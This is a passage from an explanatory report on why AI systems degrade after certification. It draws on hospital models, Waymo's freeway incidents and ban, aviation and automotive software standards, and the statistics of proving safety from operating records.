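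Other models stayed stable over time. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, studied software that finds cases of self-harm in the notes emergency nurses write when patients arrive. They developed it on notes from a large Melbourne hospital from 2012 to 2017, then tested it on 329,655 notes from the same hospital over the next four years, which included the start of the pandemic. Its score on a variant of the AUC suited to rare outcomes was 0.84 in both periods, but 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 kilometres from Melbourne. Patients there had more often taken an overdose of medication, and nurses described cases in different words.

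In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a study of Hong Kong hospitals, a model trained on patients from 2008 predicted deaths among 2018 patients with an AUC of 0.85. A model trained on 2017 patients reached 0.88, so using data nine years older lowered the AUC by only 0.03. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model for predicting deaths after surgery whose AUC fell only modestly in live use. These results are encouraging, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. The emergency department models show that ranking can hold up while the predicted probabilities become inaccurate.

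### How many models get worse with age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for a more general answer by training four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, giving 128 combinations. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in the Swiss city of Basel. The models were a linear regression, a random forest and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees), and a neural network.

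For each combination they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one they trained the model on a year of data and tested it after a randomly chosen delay. They then divided its error after the delay by its error at the time of training:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the training date, $dT$ is the model's age, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means its MSE has doubled.

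Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the combinations, meaning that the relative error rose as the model aged. They counted any rise, however small, so the figure includes slow declines as well as sudden collapses and does not mean that 91% of the models became unfit for use.

More surprisingly, models declined even though the researchers had picked datasets without abrupt changes. On the same data, a neural network worked well for about a year and then rapidly got worse, while a linear regression stayed accurate. In some other cases, errors rose and fell with the seasons.

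The 91% figure is of limited use for judging safety-critical systems, because airports and share prices made up 26 of the 32 datasets and the only medical ones concerned waiting times. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) describes degradation as a risk, not a certainty, and warns against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The Melbourne and Hong Kong results support this warning.

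### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in US cities and has recalled them several times because of particular road conditions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, after several passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. In May 2026 the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over software that let some drive into standing water.

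The problem on freeways lasted longer. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes a press event before the launch, where one of the company's engineering directors noted that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity, which both later caused trouble, can be different there.

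On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. The recall report described more than a dozen such incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. These faults need different tests, because a test of cone detection would not reveal a car that detects the cones but drives through anyway to avoid something else.

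Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing its cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing there with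 specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo said the construction zone incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated". That description is hard to reconcile with incidents involving seven cars on one day in May and three on one day in November. When a human driver makes a mistake, other drivers usually don't repeat it, but cars that share the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, one after another.

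### How a safe record can hide a dangerous weakness

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures* reports the company's analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

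Waymo estimated the figure for human drivers from police reports and applied a 32% correction because people do not report every injury crash. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35%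 lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they counted only 22% of the 736 crashes that companies had reported.

This record and the freeway ban do not contradict each other. Waymo's analysis covers only city streets, not freeways, and ends in June, before the November incidents. It also counts crashes, and the construction zone incidents on Route 101 involved none. The regulator acted because of the danger to road workers, although no one had been hurt.

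Even a serious weakness would barely show in the total if the condition were rare, just as a minefield detector's average can hide its failures on hard ground. Suppose that one mile in every 10,000 had passed through a freeway construction zone, and that Waymo's cars had crashed there 100 times as often as human drivers do on average. That would have added about ten injury crashes to the 185, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Passengers could still reasonably prefer a Waymo to a human driver for a trip across town, but a road crew on Route 101 would care only about how the cars drive in construction zones.

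In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says that driverless cars remain safer than human drivers but often cannot understand context. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites the view of Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

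Raw crash counts can make a system seem to be getting less safe when it isn't. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had put more cars on the road, and its crash rate per mile was falling.

### What caused these failures

Changed conditions are the clearest cause of the extra sepsis alerts in 2020 and of the fall in correct flags at the Veterans Health Administration. Tests run in 2018 could not have included patients with Covid-19.

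Not every change does harm. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, among the changes that can disrupt a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) found no resulting shift in the data when two hospitals switched to this test in 2015, but it did find shifts at another hospital when the number of certain other blood tests changed.

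Changes to surrounding software can cause failures even when the model stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's record system can redefine a variable, so that a model receives a different quantity under the same name. Companies also regularly update the models themselves, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) notes of approved programs for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. Some updates help, as Epic's second version did. Waymo's July update put its cars back on freeways without fixing the fault. But researchers and regulators did not show in any of these cases that an update had made a model worse, so the evidence for software updates as a cause of failure is weaker than for the other causes.

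Many of the failures came from conditions that existed before the systems were built, such as sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed, in the case of Epic's model, and school buses, in the case of Waymo. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) tested one program on images from three types of X-ray machine. Setting a separate alert level for each machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third.

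Hospitals can sometimes catch such differences before patients depend on the system. Google's mammography program had done well on 115,973 past cases from five British screening services. Researchers then installed it at 12 sites without letting it influence care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the images there differed enough that the researchers had to reset the program's alert level.

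Waymo's freeway incidents cannot be attributed to a single cause. Freeway construction zones are not new, and the company had named them as a concern before the launch, so it could have tested for them more thoroughly. But the layout of cones and closed lanes can change every night, and no test can include every layout. The company had also changed how it used the cars by sending them onto freeways. An approval based only on their record on city streets would have provided no evidence of how they would perform there.

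### The failures nobody counts

These cases prove that a system can pass its checks and then fail, but they cannot show how often this happens because the cases that become public are not a random sample.

Dramatic failures are more likely to become public than gradual declines. A video of a car trying to get past police can attract millions of views, but a risk score that is slightly too high gets no public attention. News coverage may therefore exaggerate how often systems fail dramatically and miss most of the gradual declines.

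In medicine, many failures may go unrecorded. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic did not need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for its sepsis model, no formal system monitored the model across hospitals, and nobody had to report centrally when the model led to poor care. The poor results at Michigan became known because researchers there chose to check.

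Studies of deployed models also have selection problems. Kopanitsa left out systems that staff had retrained or given new alert levels, and these may have been the worst performers or the best maintained. Rozova and colleagues tested software they had developed, and teams whose models do badly have less reason to publish.

Reporting rules for driverless cars are stricter but still leave gaps. A US federal order requires companies to report crashes, which it defines as any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property, so it does not cover a car that drives through a closed construction area without touching anything. Companies also do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive without a human driver. Waymo does so voluntarily, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate for it but not for its competitors. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data are not good enough to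 keep monitoring safety as these services expand.

Estimating how often deployed systems fail would require a list of all of them, including those their owners quietly switched off and those that ran for years without trouble. No such list exists for hospital models or driverless cars in the United States.

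## How does conventional certification handle change?

Aircraft and car makers had procedures for managing change long before they used learned components. An authority or manufacturer approves one exact version of a system for a stated use, and engineers re-examine whatever changes afterwards. This suits software that people write line by line better than it suits learned components. Aviation authorities have responded mainly by planning to approve only models that have stopped learning.

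### How engineers certify flight software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes an equivalent called ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the standard as a way to comply with their rules.

One example is the software that controls ground spoilers, the panels that flip up from the top of an aircraft's wings after landing. They destroy lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway so that the brakes grip. If they all came up in flight, the aircraft could crash.

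Engineers first assess what could happen if the software failed. They then assign it a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D software 26 and level E software none.

The engineers then write requirements. A high-level requirement might be that the spoilers come up only after touchdown. More detailed requirements turn this into rules a programmer can implement. The Airbus A320's rule, simplified, was to raise the spoilers if the pilots had armed them and either both main landing gear legs carried weight or the wheels were spinning faster than 72 knots. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement, so that the program contains nothing unplanned.

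The tests also come from the requirements. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, engineers test invalid inputs, equipment failures and poor sensor data as well as normal operation. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler rule has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

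| Spoilers armed | Weight on both legs | Wheels spinning | Spoilers come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A decision with $n$ conditions generally needs at least $n+1$ tests, rather than a test for each of the $2^n$ combinations. For ten conditions, that minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

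Finally, engineers record the exact versions of the requirements, code, tests and programming tools, and the authority approves this configuration as part of the aircraft's design. Any later change starts with an impact analysis. To lower the wheel-speed limit from 72 to 60 knots, for example, engineers trace which requirements, code and tests the change affects, check whether it creates a new hazard, and repeat the relevant tests. The cabin lighting software keeps its approval as long as the analysis shows that the change cannot affect it.

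DO-178C sets a static trust requirement for software, based on evidence that engineers worked carefully and checked the results rather than on measured performance. It does not set a maximum failure rate. Aviation authorities expect an airliner's system to have a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours, but a test that long would take one aircraft 114,000 years.

Carefully engineered software can still have the wrong requirements. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw on a very wet runway. Its left landing gear touched down about nine seconds after the right, and the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. The software followed its rule for deploying the spoilers and kept them down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Ordinary software can also fail in conditions its designers did not foresee, but in this case investigators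 could read the rule and see what was wrong with it.

### The equivalent for cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, follows much the same pattern. Engineers identify hazards, derive requirements, trace tests to them, control versions and analyse the impact of changes. They rate each hazard for severity ($S$, from 1 to 3), how often the relevant driving situation occurs ($E$, from 1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm ($C$, from 1 to 3). The standard presents the results in a table, which this sum reproduces:

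$$S+E+C=\begin{cases}10 & \text{level D, the strictest}\\ 9 & \text{level C}\\ 8 & \text{level B}\\ 7 & \text{level A}\end{cases}$$

Lower totals require only ordinary quality control. The letters run in the opposite direction to aviation's.

A hazard's rating can change even if the car does not. Suppose a fault could kill someone on a snowy road and drivers could rarely prevent the crash, so $S$ and $C$ are both 3. The hazard is level B if drivers spend less than 1% of their driving time on snow ($E$ = 2), but level D if they spend more than 10% ($E$ = 4). A company that starts selling the car in a colder country may therefore need stronger evidence for the same design.

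Authorities have a smaller role in the car industry than in aviation. US carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, which do not require them to follow ISO 26262.

### Where learned components do not fit

Both standards assume that people can write down the required behaviour in detail. Engineers can require a camera-based component to find a runway from three kilometres away in daylight, but they cannot write rules for which patterns of pixels make a runway, so they train a model on examples. Thousands or millions of numbers then determine the model's detailed behaviour, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the usual links between levels of requirements as "broken" at this point. It adds that engineers may be unable to identify every way a learned component can fail, which conventional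 failure analysis requires.

Code coverage also becomes almost meaningless, because a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. A single test image can therefore exercise nearly all the code without showing which runways the network would miss.

With a learned model, engineers have to rely much more on whether the test data represent real use. They can infer a lot about how the spoilers behave at other speeds from tests just above and below 72 knots, because the code applies one rule to all speeds. A model that recognises a runway in two photographs may still miss it in a third taken in slightly different light. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (2026), by drone-detection researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (Darling, Hesu and colleagues), lists a measure of scenario coverage comparable to code coverage as an open problem.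 The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, states that deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data.

Conventional certification also assumes that the approved version stays the same and its surroundings stay within stated limits. A model that kept learning in service would break the first assumption with every update. The second is hard to check for a learned model because engineers may not know which features of the surroundings matter. They can list the wheel speeds and loads that affect the spoiler rule, but a runway detector might be affected by the colour of the markings or a new type of lighting.

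The German Aerospace Center's *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) concludes that a requirements-driven certification framework is unsuitable for AI. The FAA does not go that far. It expects its general rules, which require a system to perform its intended function and its designers to limit the effects of failures, to be adequate for models that have stopped learning. It considers its detailed guidance on software and hardware inadequate. The FAA's view seems more accurate, because an authority can require a runway detector to be reliable without knowing how to trace its parameters.

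### Approving models that have stopped learning

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which continues to change. Designers can assure the safety of a learned model before it enters service. The aircraft's normal safety programme then monitors it, and every new version has to go through safety assurance again. For learning AI, designers would have to assure the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research problem that may need new rules, such as repeated certification.

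Engineers can replace a frozen model, one whose learning has stopped, with a new static model trained on data collected in service. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes this process and lists the evidence each model needs, including tests on unfamiliar inputs and checks that the data are representative. It does not specify how much evidence is enough.

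The roadmap is a plan rather than a regulation. Version I was first officially released in August 2024, according to FAA (2024) slides. For now, the FAA agrees on the details with companies project by project and prefers to start with lower-risk uses.

EASA has gone further towards general rules. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) gives guidance on AI that assists people or works alongside them. Proposed Issue 03, released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation that may run with no human present (EASA, 2026). The guidance centres on "learning assurance", which is EASA's counterpart to conventional software assurance and covers the data and training as well as the finished model.

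EASA's formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025 and is also its response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers must train models offline, update them through controlled, documented changes, define performance indicators, and monitor the system in service. The proposal initially limits how safety-critical AI systems can be. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will connect the general requirements to existing rules for each part of aviation, so NPA 2025-07 is not yet binding.

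Aviation companies and authorities are also writing a joint standard for learned components, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft that covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes learning in service. On aircraft, the draft applies only up to DAL C, which rules out functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It also leaves out human factors, such as whether pilots can use the system correctly.

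The draft bases safety in machine learning largely on performance thresholds and acceptable error. This adds measured performance to a field that has judged software mainly by how people develop it. As with the minefield detector, a developer would need to set separate thresholds for the conditions that matter.

The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A document on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

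Some researchers are already looking beyond the DAL C limit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) proposes a way to assure the safety of an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. Instead of a checklist of objectives, it uses the Overarching Properties, which are general conditions that a developer has to argue the system meets. They require that engineers have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way, and that anything extra in it is harmless.

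There is little experience with real approvals. The US pilots' association AOPA reported in October 2025 that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as AI, since the FAA's roadmap describes the latest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, as using risk models that engineers developed through machine learning.

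### Standards for cars that work as designed

The main gap in ISO 26262 is that it covers only malfunctions. When Waymo's cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes, every sensor and computer may have been working as designed. If the software simply failed to recognise the construction zone, that was a weakness in the design rather than a malfunction. Three newer documents deal with such weaknesses:

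| Standard | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Second edition, 2018; third in preparation |
| ISO 21448 | Designs that cannot cope with a situation, and foreseeable misuse | Full standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety problems specific to AI, such as unrepresentative training data | Interim specification, December 2024 |
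| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | Third edition, 2023 |

ISO 21448 is more explicit than most standards that engineers will not think of everything in advance. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers have to make known hazards acceptably rare or harmless, for example by improving the software or keeping the car off certain roads. They also have to search for unknown hazards through varied tests and keep watching for them after the car goes on sale.

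ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to the data, training, testing and in-use monitoring of learned components. ISO publishes a PAS (publicly available specification) when an industry needs guidance before experts can agree on a full standard.

UL 4600 requires a developer to make a complete and convincing safety case. It lists many hazards and mistakes for the developer to consider, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. The developer has to keep the safety case up to date and support its claims with measurements from operation, known as safety performance indicators.

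US federal law does not require carmakers to follow any of these standards. They mainly help companies that want to find their own mistakes, and regulators or courts that later ask whether a company followed good practice.

### The case for freezing a model

Freezing a model ensures that the version in service is the one engineers tested. If each of an airline's 500 aircraft carried a detector that continued to learn from its own flights, the airline would soon have 500 different detectors. By the earlier estimate, testing one detector in ten conditions takes about 1,500 images, so testing them all would take 750,000, and the results would be out of date as soon as the aircraft flew again.

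Identical copies also make it easier to learn from accidents. If a frozen detector fails to spot another aircraft, investigators can feed it the same images and reproduce the error, and every airline that uses the detector can learn from the result.

Engineers can also return to an earlier version if an update causes a problem. In November 2025, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. On most of the affected aircraft, technicians only had to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. If each aircraft had been learning separately, they would have had no common earlier version to reinstall.

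Freezing a system also keeps responsibility clear. The FAA holds the designer responsible for a system's performance. If a detector learned from an airline's flights and then failed, the designer could blame the airline's data and the airline could blame the learning method. In its roadmap, the FAA avoids mentioning trust in AI and warns against calling AI a copilot, because such language can suggest that the software is accountable. EASA, by contrast, calls its framework "AI trustworthiness".

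Learning in service might still be safe, but the approval would have to cover the learning process and the limits on what it could change. Aviation authorities do not yet have accepted methods for that.

### What a frozen model cannot prevent

A frozen model can become less accurate because its surroundings change, as several hospital models did. Engineers may know how to improve it but have to wait for approval, and the delay can itself do harm. Suppose a fleet's frozen traffic detector misses 30 aircraft a month and a retrained version would miss 10. Each month of checks costs 20 avoidable misses. But if one retrained version in twenty has a hidden flaw that would cause 1,000 misses before engineers withdrew it, releasing updates without checks costs an average of

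$$\frac{1}{20}\times 1{,}000=50 \text{ misses.}$$

A check that catches every such flaw is worthwhile if it takes less than two and a half months. Slower checks would do more harm than good unless the airline could switch the detector off or restrict its use in the meantime. So whether every update should need fresh approval depends on how often updates go wrong and how quickly authorities can check them, and there is little published evidence on either. In medicine, US regulators can approve some planned changes in advance, which avoids part of the delay.

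Conventional certification includes oversight after deployment, although critics sometimes describe it as a single check beforehand. Manufacturers and airlines have to report serious failures and defects, and authorities can order repairs, restrict how aircraft fly or ground them. Carmakers have to recall vehicles with safety defects.

These procedures can deal with a change in surroundings even when the product stays the same. In December 2021, shortly before US phone companies switched on new 5G transmitters near airports, the FAA issued airworthiness directives because it feared that the signals could disturb radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground. The altimeters had not changed since the FAA approved them. The directives prohibited certain low-visibility landings wherever the FAA identified a risk of interference, and the agency later required airlines to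 use altimeters that could tolerate the signals.

The FAA intends to use the same safety programmes to handle changes in the environment around learned components. It had advance notice of the 5G transmitters because phone companies need a licence to use new frequencies, but aircraft manufacturers do not get notice every time an airport repaints its runway markings or a new model of drone goes on sale.

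Errors by a learned component can also go unnoticed. Pilots report a jammed spoiler because they can see that it has jammed. But if a camera system misses a small aircraft that passes at a safe distance, neither the pilots nor the airline may ever find out. To find the error, someone would have to compare the system's output with radar records or another reliable source. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data, but does not prescribe a method.

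The National Academies study describes what frequent model updates would require of the US Air Force. Aircraft would have to record sensor data in a form that engineers could use to test and retrain models, then send it somewhere with enough computing power. The study found that the Air Force was not prepared for this. It also warned that units near the front might have too little bandwidth to send the data back, especially during a conflict, and would need people who could retrain and retest models in the field.

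## How much does past safe operation prove after a change?

A long record of safe operation is evidence that a system is safe, and companies want to count it when they move the system to a new place or update its software. Statistics can show how strong that evidence is. Ruling out rare failures takes a very long record even if nothing changes, and a change in operating conditions can make most of that record irrelevant.

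### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for $N$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda N}$. After a failure-free run, engineers can rule out any rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

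By a statistical rule called the rule of three, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure could still fail about once every 333 hours. That rate is an upper bound at 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company would need

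$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a company releases its cars. Waymo's 271 million miles on city streets come close to the 275 million, but they span several cities and software versions, so they don't test one system in constant conditions.

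### The limits that engineers found in 1993

The problem was already familiar in aviation, and two papers had explained it in 1993. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, criticised the RAND work for mentioning neither paper.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

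The two NASA researchers also asked whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. They added that even more testing would be needed if the failure rate varied over time.

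Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. An observer who begins with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure should put the chance of another $t$ failure-free hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a period of failure-free operation, the system has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. An observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

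Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record. But if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ projects, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that it will succeed in the next. After ten successes, the chance that the next project will fail is still one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it into a figure for a different one.

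Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to the 1993 paper, that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers, for example, now allow far more simulated testing, but engineers then have to ask whether the simulator is accurate. The follow-up corrected many readers' belief that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

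### What a change of conditions does to the evidence

Suppose a driverless shuttle runs for 100,000 hours, 99% in dry weather and 1% in snow, without a dangerous failure. The rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in 100,000 hours. The operator then moves the shuttle to a colder city, where it spends half its time in snow.

Write $\lambda_A$ for the failure rate in dry weather and $\lambda_B$ for the rate in snow. The chance of the shuttle's failure-free record is $e^{-(99{,}000\lambda_A+1{,}000\lambda_B)}$. Engineers can again rule out any pair of rates that makes this less than 5%, which leaves

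$$99{,}000\,\lambda_A+1{,}000\,\lambda_B\le 3.$$

The failure rate in the new city is $0.5\lambda_A+0.5\lambda_B$. It is highest if the shuttle never fails in dry weather and all the undetected risk lies in snow. Then $\lambda_B$ could be as high as 3 in 1,000 hours, and the new city's rate could be 1.5 in 1,000 hours. That is fifty times the original bound, although the shuttle has not changed and has never failed.

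The factor of fifty comes from the increase in snow from 1% to 50% of use. In general, if $w_c$ is a condition's share of past use and $w'_c$ its share of future use, the new bound is

$$\frac{3}{N}\times\max_c\frac{w'_c}{w_c}.$$

An increase in snow from 1% to 2% doubles the bound. If the shuttle had never driven in snow, its record would set no limit on how often it might fail there. The operator would need another 49,000 failure-free hours in snow to restore the original bound in the new city.

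After a software update, the new version starts with no operating hours. The old version's record counts as evidence of the new version's safety only if engineers can link the two versions' failure rates.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually has knowledge of a system beyond its operating record, and a Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge. But the calculation normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are rare or absent, details of this distribution that nobody can justify may determine the result.

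Strigini (2025) gave the example of a newly certified airliner. Suppose 90% of new models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in every hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000 on each flight, nearly all of it from the bad models. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear plant as evidence that safety assessments can occasionally be badly wrong.

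Safe flights soon remove this doubt, because a model with one accident per hundred flights would almost certainly crash within 1,000. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk is only about 1.5 in ten million. But if the bad models have one accident in 10,000 flights instead, they would complete 1,000 flights safely about 90% of the time, and the remaining risk would be about 90 in ten million, or sixty times higher. The less dangerous fault leaves passengers at greater risk after the test because the test is more likely to miss it.

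Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids having to guess how bad the bad models are. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states only beliefs that they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$."
2. They consider every prior distribution that fits those beliefs.
3. They update each distribution with the operating record.
4. They report the lowest resulting confidence in the claim they want to make.

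There are infinitely many distributions, so researchers prove mathematically which one gives the worst result. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit $p$. In the worst case, if the system misses its target, its rate is only just above $p$, where failure-free operation is least able to reveal the problem. After $n$ failure-free miles, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

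$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the RAND example. If an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If the prior confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. The reduction in miles therefore depends on how well the company can justify the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this justification might come from a simple backup system that can stop the car without using learned components, since engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods.

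### Carrying evidence across a change

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to work out how quickly an operator can expand a fleet. They calculated the chance of operating without an accident for a limited future period, which is easier to establish than a very low failure rate.

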